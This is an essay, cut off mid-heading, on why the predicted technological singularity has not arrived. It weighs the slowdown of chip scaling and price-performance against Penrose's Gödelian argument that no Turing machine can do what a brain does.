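# Why the Singularity has not arrived: Moore's law, brain emulation and the rival explanations

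## What was predicted, and for when

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people drive technical progress so fast that people can no longer foresee or follow it. Mathematicians, computer scientists and inventors have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century, and several of them predicted dates for it, some of which have passed. People who think it is overdue tend to argue either that computer chips no longer improve as fast as they once did, or that a digital computer cannot do what a brain does, at least not without using too much time and energy. These explanations are needed only if the singularity is late, which depends on what the forecasters meant and which years they named.

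### What the word means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to technology. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster progress, which seemed to approach a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted this recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds.

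The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that Vinge reprinted, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought that building the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

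Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He argued that our models of the future will stop working once minds greater than ours drive progress, and that rapid progress without such minds would produce only a glut of technical riches. He named four ways such minds could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

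In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil placed the singularity after the arrival of machines that match human intelligence. He expected it to come when machines redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles and people without enhancement can no longer keep up. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), used the word for a merger in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and multiply their intelligence millions of times. He added that the word is a metaphor and that he does not expect rates of change to become infinite. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined a singularity strictly, as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, but he thought that the laws of physics probably rule this out and that a very large finite change would be close enough.

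Whether the singularity has arrived can depend on which of these definitions is used. If machines did all the research but nobody had linked a brain to them, it would have arrived by Vinge's definition but not by Kurzweil's 2024 definition.

### Some computing terms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many writers also use the name loosely for a different trend, the growth of price-performance, or the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Price-performance can improve even when Moore's law does not hold. Kurzweil traces its growth back to the electromechanical calculators of the 1880s, long before anyone made a transistor, and expects it to continue after transistors reach their physical limits.

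A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. Older forecasts count instructions or "calculations" per second. These units are not the same, but the difference matters little in comparisons that may be off by a factor of ten or more.

Hutter assumes that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature, including the human mind and body. This assumption is called the physical Church–Turing thesis. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. Ordinary digital computers can compute only what a Turing machine can, and a faster chip only computes it sooner. So if brains did something that no Turing machine can do, these computers couldn't reproduce it, however many times their speed doubled.

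Brain emulation means running a model of a particular brain, built from its measured structure, that behaves as that brain does. An AI system that learns from text or images is not an emulation, even if its design is partly inspired by neurons. When asked whether engineers would simply copy a human brain into a supercomputer, Kurzweil answered that they would learn the brain's methods and add them to the AI toolkit. The route he expected to human-level AI was therefore not quite emulation.

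### The forecasts and their grounds

I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Later forecasters based their predictions much more on the price of computing.

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, turned the intelligence explosion into equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on artificial researchers, on a scale where *R* = 1 would add the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at constant prices. Then

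d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The community grows as fast as money can buy computing, and computing gets cheaper in proportion to the number of researchers working on it. With human researchers alone, Solomonoff reckoned, the cost halved every four years, which fixes *A* at about 0.173. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because *c* is squared in the equation, it grows faster than any exponential and becomes infinite in a finite time, which is 4.6 years if *R* is 1 and 11.1 years if *R* is 0.1.

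To get a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, about enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. Starting in 2025 and spending $10 million a year (*R* = 0.1) leads to the "infinity point" in about 2036. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold. He recognized that the whole forecast depended on computing costs continuing to fall. The calculation also assumes that the necessary software exists. Solomonoff thought this software required a general theory of problem solving, which he expected within 1 to 50 years, more likely 2 to 25.

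The roboticist Hans Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his predicted date for human-equivalent machines had moved. In 1974 he put the brain at about a trillion operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do, and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in about ten years. His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". No Apollo programme for AI followed. By the end of the 1970s he was allowing twenty years, given the sort of effort that went into weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had also given up on a dedicated supercomputer, and estimated instead that a $10,000 machine would be powerful enough by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap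 machines to have suitable hardware in the 2020s.

By then, Moravec's estimate of the brain's power had grown a hundredfold, and he had stopped counting on a government to pay. Slowing chips did not cause the delay in his forecast. Computers in AI laboratories stayed at about a million operations per second until around 1990, but they got cheaper, and Moravec found that computing costs began falling faster in the 1990s. This is his own retrospective account, but it shows that a forecast can slip by decades while the hardware trend behind it holds.

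Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of hardware. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge named fixed years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Seventeen years later, in *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the same window and judged that hardware was still improving as Moravec had projected.

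Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted AI able to do basically anything a human can by 2029. He has also long predicted the singularity for 2045. Along the way, he expected a machine doing 10¹⁶ calculations a second for about $1,000 by 2020, effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and both the hardware and the software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed the argument for 2045 and found that it was mostly an extrapolation of hardware progress, combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society.

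| Forecaster | Event | Date | Main grounds | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Neural circuitry; machines that design machines | Failed |
| Moravec, 1970s | Human-equivalent machine | 1980s | Falling transistor prices and a very large project | Failed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | AI far beyond the whole computer-science community | About 2036 | Falling computing costs, then AI speeding up the fall | Open |
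| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware trend | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap hardware fit for humanlike robots | 2020s | Computing power per $1,000 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2029 | Price-performance and brain research | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Price-performance | Open |

Good gave only a probability, so one miss does not prove him wrong, but the twentieth century ended without his machine. The table simplifies Vinge's prediction. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he predicted that the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. Whether they did depends on whether one counts only chips or methods too. The window he gave for superhuman intelligence itself has four years left.

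Kurzweil's predicted dates have not yet passed, but some of the progress he expected before them is late. Nobody has an effective model of a whole human brain, and computing has improved more slowly than he predicted. In 2005 he put the doubling time of price-performance at about a year. In 2024 he reported that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and concluded that the singularity was on schedule. That increase is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in roughly eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000. At the slower rate, making up the shortfall takes about six years, which is a much bigger problem for his 2029 forecast than for his 2045 one.

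In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil in *The Singularity has been postponed*. In the review, he called Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's argument. "Postponed" is an odd word, because the best-known predicted date for the singularity is still nineteen years away. Several technology executives declared in 2026 that the singularity had already begun.

Most of these dates are based on hardware trends, so a slowdown in hardware would remove the reason to believe them. The Singularity might still arrive, though, by a method that needs less hardware than the forecasters assumed.

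### How Vinge thought it might fail

Both of the usual explanations appear in Vinge's 1993 essay, under the heading "Can the Singularity be Avoided?". Vinge tried to imagine what people would see if the singularity were not going to happen. He began with two philosophical critics of machine minds, Roger Penrose and John Searle. Penrose argues that human understanding goes beyond anything an algorithm can do, and Searle argues that a computer can manipulate symbols without understanding them.

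He then turned to the brain's computing power, describing an August 1992 workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. The participants generally agreed that a mind could exist on something other than biological tissue, but disagreed about how much hardware it would need. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's view that computers were ten to forty years from matching it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than scientists generally believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might be too weak by a factor of as much as ten billion.

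If that last group was right, or if Penrose or Searle was, Vinge thought there might never be a singularity. Instead, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work needed to keep improving it. Chips grow more complex with each generation, and human engineers can manage that for a while, but eventually they need machines to take over the designing. If machines cannot match a brain, they cannot take over that work. The world would end up with very powerful hardware that it could not improve further. Vinge expected people to remember the period as a golden age, and also as the end of progress.

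In this account, chip progress slows because machines fail to match the brain, which leaves chip design to humans. People who blame Moore's law today usually reverse cause and effect, arguing that machines fail to match the brain because chip progress slowed for independent reasons.

Vinge's order also matters to his argument, because powerful neurons alone would only delay the singularity. Ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings, so at one doubling every two years, steady progress from 1992 would close even that gap in the late 2050s. To conclude that the singularity will never arrive, Vinge needs the hardware curve to flatten before the gap closes. Penrose's explanation does not depend on the curve, because if the brain does something no algorithm can do, more hardware of the same kind is useless.

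A flattening curve would therefore confirm Vinge's account only if the cause were a shortage of design ability, the symptom he described. Trouble with heat or with the size of atoms would be a separate obstacle.

### What an explanation of a delay has to show

An obstacle explains why something is late only if four conditions hold:

1. A due date has passed without the event.
2. The obstacle is real, and it arose in time to matter.
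3. It blocks every practical route.
4. Without it, the event would have come.

A proposed obstacle, such as a slowdown in Moore's law, can explain why the Singularity has not arrived only if the predicted date has passed and the obstacle arose early enough to cause the delay. There must also have been no other route to the Singularity that avoided the obstacle, and no second obstacle that would have prevented it anyway.

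"Practical" in the third condition means able to get there by the due date. A three-hour detour is not practical if it gets the guest there after dinner. An obstacle that only slows progress can therefore meet the condition for an early date and fail it for a later one. The fourth condition needs care when there are two obstacles. If the bridge is closed and the guest is also ill, removing only one obstacle changes nothing, so one has to test the two together.

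A slowdown in computing that began after 2000 cannot explain why Good's machine failed to appear, because his date passed at the end of that year. By Moravec's figures, computer performance was doubling about every twelve months in the late 1990s, faster than in any earlier decade. The timing does not rule out a limit on what digital computers can do, because any such limit would already have existed in 1965.

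## The view that slowing chips are the obstacle

Most of the predicted dates came from extrapolating the fall in computing costs, so the simplest explanation of a delay is that costs began to fall more slowly. On this view, the forecasters chose the right target, a machine as powerful as a brain at a price people could pay, and were wrong only about how soon chips would reach it. In notes for a talk at the USENIX computing conference, Vinge (2005) described four futures, three of which he based on Moore's law. The singularity was the one in which hardware kept improving exponentially for long enough to create our "post-human successors". If growth levelled off first, he expected "Legacy Software Forever", a future of bloated programs and huge failed projects in which programmers either dig through old code or rewrite what already exists.

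Part of the hardware trend did break in the mid-2000s. Engineers understand why, and the people who worked out the rule that failed had identified its weakness thirty years earlier.

### Moore's law in 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild, was originally writing about cost. Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. With too many, though, more of the chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

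He also thought it was possible to remove the heat from tens of thousands of components on one piece of silicon. A chip is flat, so every component lies close to a surface that can be cooled, and smaller circuits can run faster on the same power per unit of area.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained how the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, which filled space that insulation and wiring had taken up. The little space left allowed perhaps another factor of four, so Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, which is the version of Moore's law that people quote today.

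### Why smaller transistors used to run faster without running hotter

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. A separate rule, Dennard scaling, explains why chips also got faster. It is named after Robert Dennard of IBM, who worked with Gaensslen and colleagues to calculate what happens when engineers shrink a transistor in every direction at once (*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, 1974).

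A transistor is a switch. A voltage on its gate, which sits on a thin layer of insulator, allows current to flow through the silicon underneath. Suppose engineers divide every length by a factor *k*, including the thickness of the insulator, and divide every voltage by *k* as well. (They also have to add *k* times as many impurity atoms to the silicon.) The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and electrons move as fast as before. The current *I* falls by a factor of *k*. Capacitance *C*, the charge stored per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it also falls by *k*. The rest follows:

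Switching time: *CV*/*I* → (1/*k*)(1/*k*)/(1/*k*) = 1/*k*

Power per transistor: *VI* → (1/*k*)(1/*k*) = 1/*k*²

Power per unit of area: (1/*k*²)/(1/*k*²) = 1

With *k* = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, switches them 40% faster and gives off no more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors at two sizes, with *k* = 5. When they rescaled the voltages and currents fivefold, the two sets of measurements nearly matched.

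The same paper noted that one property did not scale. A transistor turns on when its gate reaches a threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through below the threshold because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get across. This leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature, which doesn't change when the transistor shrinks.

By 2005 leakage had become the main problem in chip design. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, calculated that each tenfold cut in leakage takes about 0.08 volts of extra threshold voltage, so lowering the threshold from 0.4 volts to 0.2 would multiply leakage by about 300. Designers accepted some leakage, since the most efficient compromise let it reach about 30% of the power used for switching, but they could not keep lowering the threshold. The supply voltage has to stay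 well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so it could not keep falling in step with transistor size, as it had through the late 1990s. From the 130-nanometre generation onwards it fell slowly or not at all.

If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking the transistors makes a chip of the same area give off more heat. The energy of one switching event is proportional to *CV*², which falls only by a factor of *k*, while *k*² times as many transistors fit in the same area. The chip therefore gives off *k* times as much heat at the same clock speed, and *k*² times as much if it also runs *k* times faster. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006), Dennard, Cai and Kumar updated the scaling rules for a constant voltage and looked for ways to save energy.

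By then, chips could not tolerate any extra heat. Clock speeds had been doubling with each generation, much faster than Dennard's rule allows, because designers also divided the work into shorter steps. Horowitz and colleagues found that power per unit of area had risen thirtyfold even while voltages were still falling. Clock speeds then rose much more slowly. Desktop processors reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and twenty years later the fastest ran at about 6 gigahertz.

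### Dark silicon

Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used them to build several processors, or cores, side by side. *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) argued that heat would soon limit this approach as well. If running all of a chip's transistors at once would overheat it, some have to stay switched off, and engineers call the idle part "dark silicon". The paper's model predicted that 21% of a chip would have to be dark at the 22-nanometre generation and more than half at 8 nanometres. It also predicted that typical parallel programs would run at most 7.9 times faster on average by 2024, compared with 32 times faster if their speed doubled with each of the five generations.

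This is the best evidence that the slowdown was large, but it concerns general-purpose programs, which often contain steps that have to run one after another. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which thousands of simple units can do at the same time. Heat still limits those units, but the other limit on multicore chips, the shortage of work that can be split up, is much less of a problem.

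### Where shrinking stands in late 2026

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its N2 process at the end of 2025. N2 packs transistors 15 to 20% more densely than the process before it, according to Jacobs in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*. The next full step is A14, which TSMC (2025) promised would have over 20% more logic density than N2 and enter production in 2028. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that, at a workshop in November 2026, the company put the gain at 23% over N2P, an improved N2, and scheduled mass production for the second half of 2028. TSMC (2026) describes A13, due a year after A14, as a direct shrink of A14 that saves 6% of the area.

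Density rises by 20 to 25% from N2 to A14, over about three years. It would take roughly ten years to double at that pace. At Moore's 1975 rate, density would increase 2.8-fold in three years.

Transistors may also be getting more expensive. The News International's *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028* gives an estimate of $45,000 for an A14 wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, against about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre one. A wafer that costs 50% more and holds 23% more transistors makes each transistor about 22% more expensive. These are outside estimates of early prices, and they leave out defects. If they are about right, the trend towards cheaper components that Moore described in 1965 has reversed for the most advanced chips.

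TSMC is also joining more silicon together in each package. It now makes packages with 5.5 times the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. It plans to raise the multiple to 14 for 2028, enough for about ten large processor chips and twenty stacks of memory. This adds transistors without making them smaller, and the buyer has to pay for the extra silicon and cool it.

The most detailed public long-term plan comes from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops manufacturing methods with the chip companies. Its page *Logic CMOS scaling* acknowledges that shrinking no longer improves performance as much as it did. The roadmap imec published in mid-2026 runs to a "0.3-nanometre" generation in 2038. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* reports that an earlier imec plan had put that generation in 2035. Generation names stopped describing the size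 of anything on the chip long ago. The spacing between neighbouring transistor gates is a better guide, and imec expects it to shrink little after about 2030, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). Xataka reports that the spacing will be 42 nanometres by then.

After 2030, much of the gain in density is supposed to come from stacking. Ordinary circuits use two complementary types of transistor side by side, and imec wants to put one on top of the other. In the mid-2026 roadmap, these stacked transistors could arrive in 2033. In November, imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that commercial use would have to wait until 2036, according to *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Kurzweil had counted on some new technology to take over as the old one ran out, but this one has slipped by three years.

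In line with the roadmap, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in density, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl", and that massive research efforts are yielding small gains during the industry's biggest boom so far.

### Physical limits

Some of the obstacles ahead are matters of engineering and money, but others, such as tunnelling, come from physics. An electron can pass through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over, and the chance of this rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. By the early 2000s the insulator under a transistor's gate was about 1.2 nanometres thick, only a few atoms, and current was leaking through it. Manufacturers reduced this leakage by switching to materials that do the same job in a thicker layer, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law*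 puts total leakage today at nearly the same order of magnitude as the power used for switching.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so each operation uses around 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 200 million times Landauer's limit. Each operation involves thousands of bits, so the energy used per bit is something like 100,000 times the limit.

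Ordinary chips can't close most of that gap, because their transistors signal to each other by charging and discharging wires. One micrometre of wire has a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads, so charging it to 0.7 volts and back uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules. That is some 30,000 times Landauer's limit, however small the transistors are. Halving the voltage would cut the energy by a factor of four but slow the chip down considerably. Making the average wire ten times shorter would save another factor of ten. As a rough guess, conventional designs might still cut the energy of moving a bit by a factor of a few tens, and engineers could save more by moving fewer bits.

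### What a dollar buys

Price-performance matters more than density for testing the forecasts, since Moravec and Kurzweil both counted computing per dollar. It has also held up far better than density. The research group Epoch AI divided the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, adjusting for inflation and for the precision of the arithmetic. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, the result grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. There was little growth until mid-2024, then a sharp rise as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so three years is a short period for judging a trend. However, a longer comparison also gives a doubling every 1.7 years, with Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 doing about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 of 2016.

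These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs run slower. The prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much peak speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. Some of the apparent physical limit on speed per dollar is therefore due to limited competition.

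In 2005, Vinge thought that even if hardware in general levelled off, progress would probably continue on "simple, large structures" such as memory and signal-processing circuits. AI chips roughly fit that description, because they consist largely of many copies of the same arithmetic unit, with memory beside them.

### How far behind Kurzweil's curve

Over the 21 years from 2005 to 2026, the yearly doubling that Kurzweil assumed would give a factor of 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. Doubling every 1.7 years, Epoch AI's recent rate, would give 12.4 doublings, a factor of about 5,200. The shortfall is a factor of about 400, which would take about 15 more years to make up at the slower rate. This calculation is an illustration, because it applies Epoch AI's recent rate to the whole period.

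Kurzweil's own count, 11,200-fold by about 2023, is kinder to him. Adding three years at Epoch AI's rate brings it to about 38,000.

| Path since 2005 | Growth by 2026 | Shortfall | Years to make it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year, as Kurzweil assumed | 2,100,000 | None | None |
| Kurzweil's count to 2023, then Epoch AI's rate | 38,000 | 55-fold | 10 |
| Epoch AI's rate throughout | 5,200 | 400-fold | 15 |

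The gap widens with time. If the singularity required as much computing per dollar as yearly doubling would have supplied by 2045, doubling every 1.7 years would supply it in 2073. The same calculation moves 2029 to 2046. The view is most persuasive here, because anyone who trusted Kurzweil's reasoning in 2005 and now uses the measured rate should add decades to his dates.

It is less clear that growth in computing power slowed. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for the computing capacity of personal computers between 1975 and 2009. Had that rate continued from 2005, capacity would have grown about 16,000-fold by 2026, only three times the growth from a doubling time of 1.7 years. Capacity per machine isn't the same as capacity per dollar, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that most of the shortfall comes from Kurzweil's choice of rate,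 which required the exceptional pace of the late 1990s to last for decades.

### Whether more computing would have been enough

Even a 400-fold shortfall in computing explains the missing singularity only if the extra computing would have produced one. Solomonoff and Kurzweil were also counting on new methods, which cheaper chips would not have supplied directly. Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that computing has mattered more than anyone's theory. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) attributes most of AI's progress to scale, and notes that models trained with more computing power and data have consistently performed better.

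The same finding is a problem for those who blame slowing chips, because a laboratory can get more computing by spending more, even if computing doesn't get cheaper. Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that multiplies it by 400 in less than four years. Anyone who blames the chips has to show either that this spending failed to make up for the slowdown in chips, or that a singularity depends on how much computing ordinary buyers can afford, not on how much the richest laboratories can.

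## The view that no Turing machine can do what a brain does

If laboratories can make up for slower chips by spending more, something other than chips must explain why the Singularity has not arrived. The forecasters may have picked the wrong kind of machine, because a brain may do something that no Turing machine can. Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematician and physicist whom Vinge mentioned in 1993, is the best-known defender of this view. He looks for this ability in mathematics, where logicians can prove exact limits on what a machine can do.

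### Two theses with similar names

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" or "mechanical" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines such a method as a finite number of exact instructions that give the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, and that a person could follow with only pencil and paper and without insight or ingenuity. The thesis leaves open whether people can also do things by insight that no rule captures. It therefore doesn't support a common reply to Penrose, which is that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing settled the matter in 1936 by showing that a Turing machine can compute anything.

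Pigliucci (2013) complained that defenders of machine minds often overlook this. The philosopher Jack Copeland coined the term "Church–Turing fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can compute mental processes. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, on The Brains Blog, describes a philosopher's astonishment at finding the fallacy in an encyclopedia entry he had written on artificial intelligence.

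Hutter assumed the physical Church–Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. If it is true, a Turing machine can simulate a brain, whatever methods the brain's owner uses to think. Penrose can therefore be right only if the thesis is false and some physical process that no Turing machine can simulate affects neurons.

The known laws of physics support fairly well the thesis that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system does, because a computer can calculate the consequences of the standard equations to any desired accuracy. There are odd exceptions. *The Wave Equation with Computable Initial Data Such That Its Unique Solution Is Not Computable* (Pour-El and Richards, 1981) describes a starting wave that a Turing machine can compute but whose later shape it cannot. The starting wave has to be extremely jagged, however, and *Is Wave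 Propagation Computable or Can Wave Computers Beat the Turing Machine?* (Weihrauch and Zhong, 2002) shows that the later wave is computable under a more realistic account of what a physicist can measure. Nobody has built a device that computes something a Turing machine cannot.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's main argument that brains can do what no Turing machine can comes from logic. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules that a machine can apply. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic, or prove its own consistency. For each such system he constructed a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

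The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows no machine can be a complete model of a mind. On his account, any machine that produces mathematical truths corresponds to a formal system. The machine cannot prove that system's Gödel sentence, but a person who examines the machine can see that the sentence is true.

Penrose (1989) took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind*, and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) gave a version about computer programs that run forever. Number all the programs, and let C*q*(*n*) be the program with number *q* running on the input *n*. Suppose *A* is a program that contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. *A* takes *q* and *n*, and if it stops, that counts as a demonstration that C*q*(*n*) runs forever. *A* may fail to reach an answer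 in many cases, but it must be sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong one. Then:

1. If *A*(*q*, *n*) stops, C*q*(*n*) never stops.
2. This holds when *q* equals *n*, so if *A*(*n*, *n*) stops, C*n*(*n*) never stops.
3. *A*(*n*, *n*) is itself a program with a single input, so it is somewhere on the list. Call its number *k*, so that *A*(*n*, *n*) is the same computation as C*k*(*n*).
4. Now let *n* be *k*. *A*(*k*, *k*) is the same computation as C*k*(*k*).
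5. By step 2, if *A*(*k*, *k*) stops, C*k*(*k*) never stops. Since they are one computation, it cannot stop.

So C*k*(*k*) runs forever, and *A* never establishes this. But the reader has established it, so *A* does not contain all of our methods. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound.

The mathematics is correct, and the dispute is about the assumption that *A* is sound. The five steps prove that if *A* is sound, C*k*(*k*) never stops, and a machine can prove this too. To do better than the machine, a person must know that *A* is sound and so conclude that C*k*(*k*) never stops. Knowing this seems easy when *A* is a short list of familiar axioms. But if *A* is supposed to be the whole of a person's own mathematical reasoning, that person must know that their reasoning could never lead to a contradiction.

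Good mathematicians have been wrong about whether their axioms were consistent. Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Church published a new foundation for logic in 1932, and by 1935 two of his students, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, had proved it inconsistent. Turing drew the implication for machines in a 1947 lecture, fourteen years before Lucas's paper: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

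Paul Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, showed that Lucas's argument still allows a person to be a Turing machine, provided that the person cannot both find out which one and know that it is sound. Penrose thinks this unlikely. He doubts that natural selection would have given our ancestors an algorithm for advanced mathematics too obscure for mathematicians to recognise. He also argues that if engineers built a mathematical robot, they would know the procedures that produced it. But knowing a program does not mean knowing that it is sound. The makers of today's language models have the full program, including every parameter, and know that it makes mistakes. Penrose's argument does not limit what such a program can get right.

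Penrose had a second argument, intended to avoid this objection. Suppose I am the formal system *F*. I believe that my reasoning is sound, so I must believe that *F* is sound, and that it stays sound when I add the statement "I am *F*". I can then see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove that sentence, although it contains everything I can establish once I suppose that I am *F*. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*. David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, traced the contradiction to my certainty that I am sound, rather than to the supposition that I am *F*. On modest assumptions, anyone who is certain of their own soundness ends up in a contradiction, whether or not they are a machine. The argument therefore gives us reason to doubt our soundness, but doesn't show whether we are machines.

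The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, found several technical errors in Penrose's logic. Penrose accepted some of the corrections but denied that they affected his conclusion. Feferman had some sympathy with that conclusion, because mathematicians find proofs through hunches and heuristics rather than by mechanically deriving consequences from axioms, but he didn't think Gödel's theorem established it. Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized*, then wrote out the arguments in formal systems with explicit symbols for truth and knowledge. The principles of these systems imply Gödel's 1951 conclusion that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no mind could ever solve. Koellner showed that the same principles do not settle which is true.

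Even if the argument worked, everything a person does in a lifetime would still be computable in a trivial sense. A person lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, and noise blurs the senses, so only a finite amount of information gets in. At an assumed rate of a billion bits a second, a lifetime's input is about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bits, and the number of possible lifetimes is 2 raised to that power. A table could list what the person would do at every moment of each one, with probabilities wherever the brain acts at random. The table would be far too big to fit in the universe, but it is finite, and a Turing machine can look things up in any finite table. The theorems that humans will ever prove are computable in the same sense, if their number is finite.

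So Lucas and Penrose must mean an idealised mathematician with unlimited time, memory and paper, whereas forecasters of the Singularity were talking about machines that outperform actual people. If the only program that matched a person were a table of that size, it would be useless, but because of inefficiency rather than uncomputability.

### Penrose and Hameroff's physics

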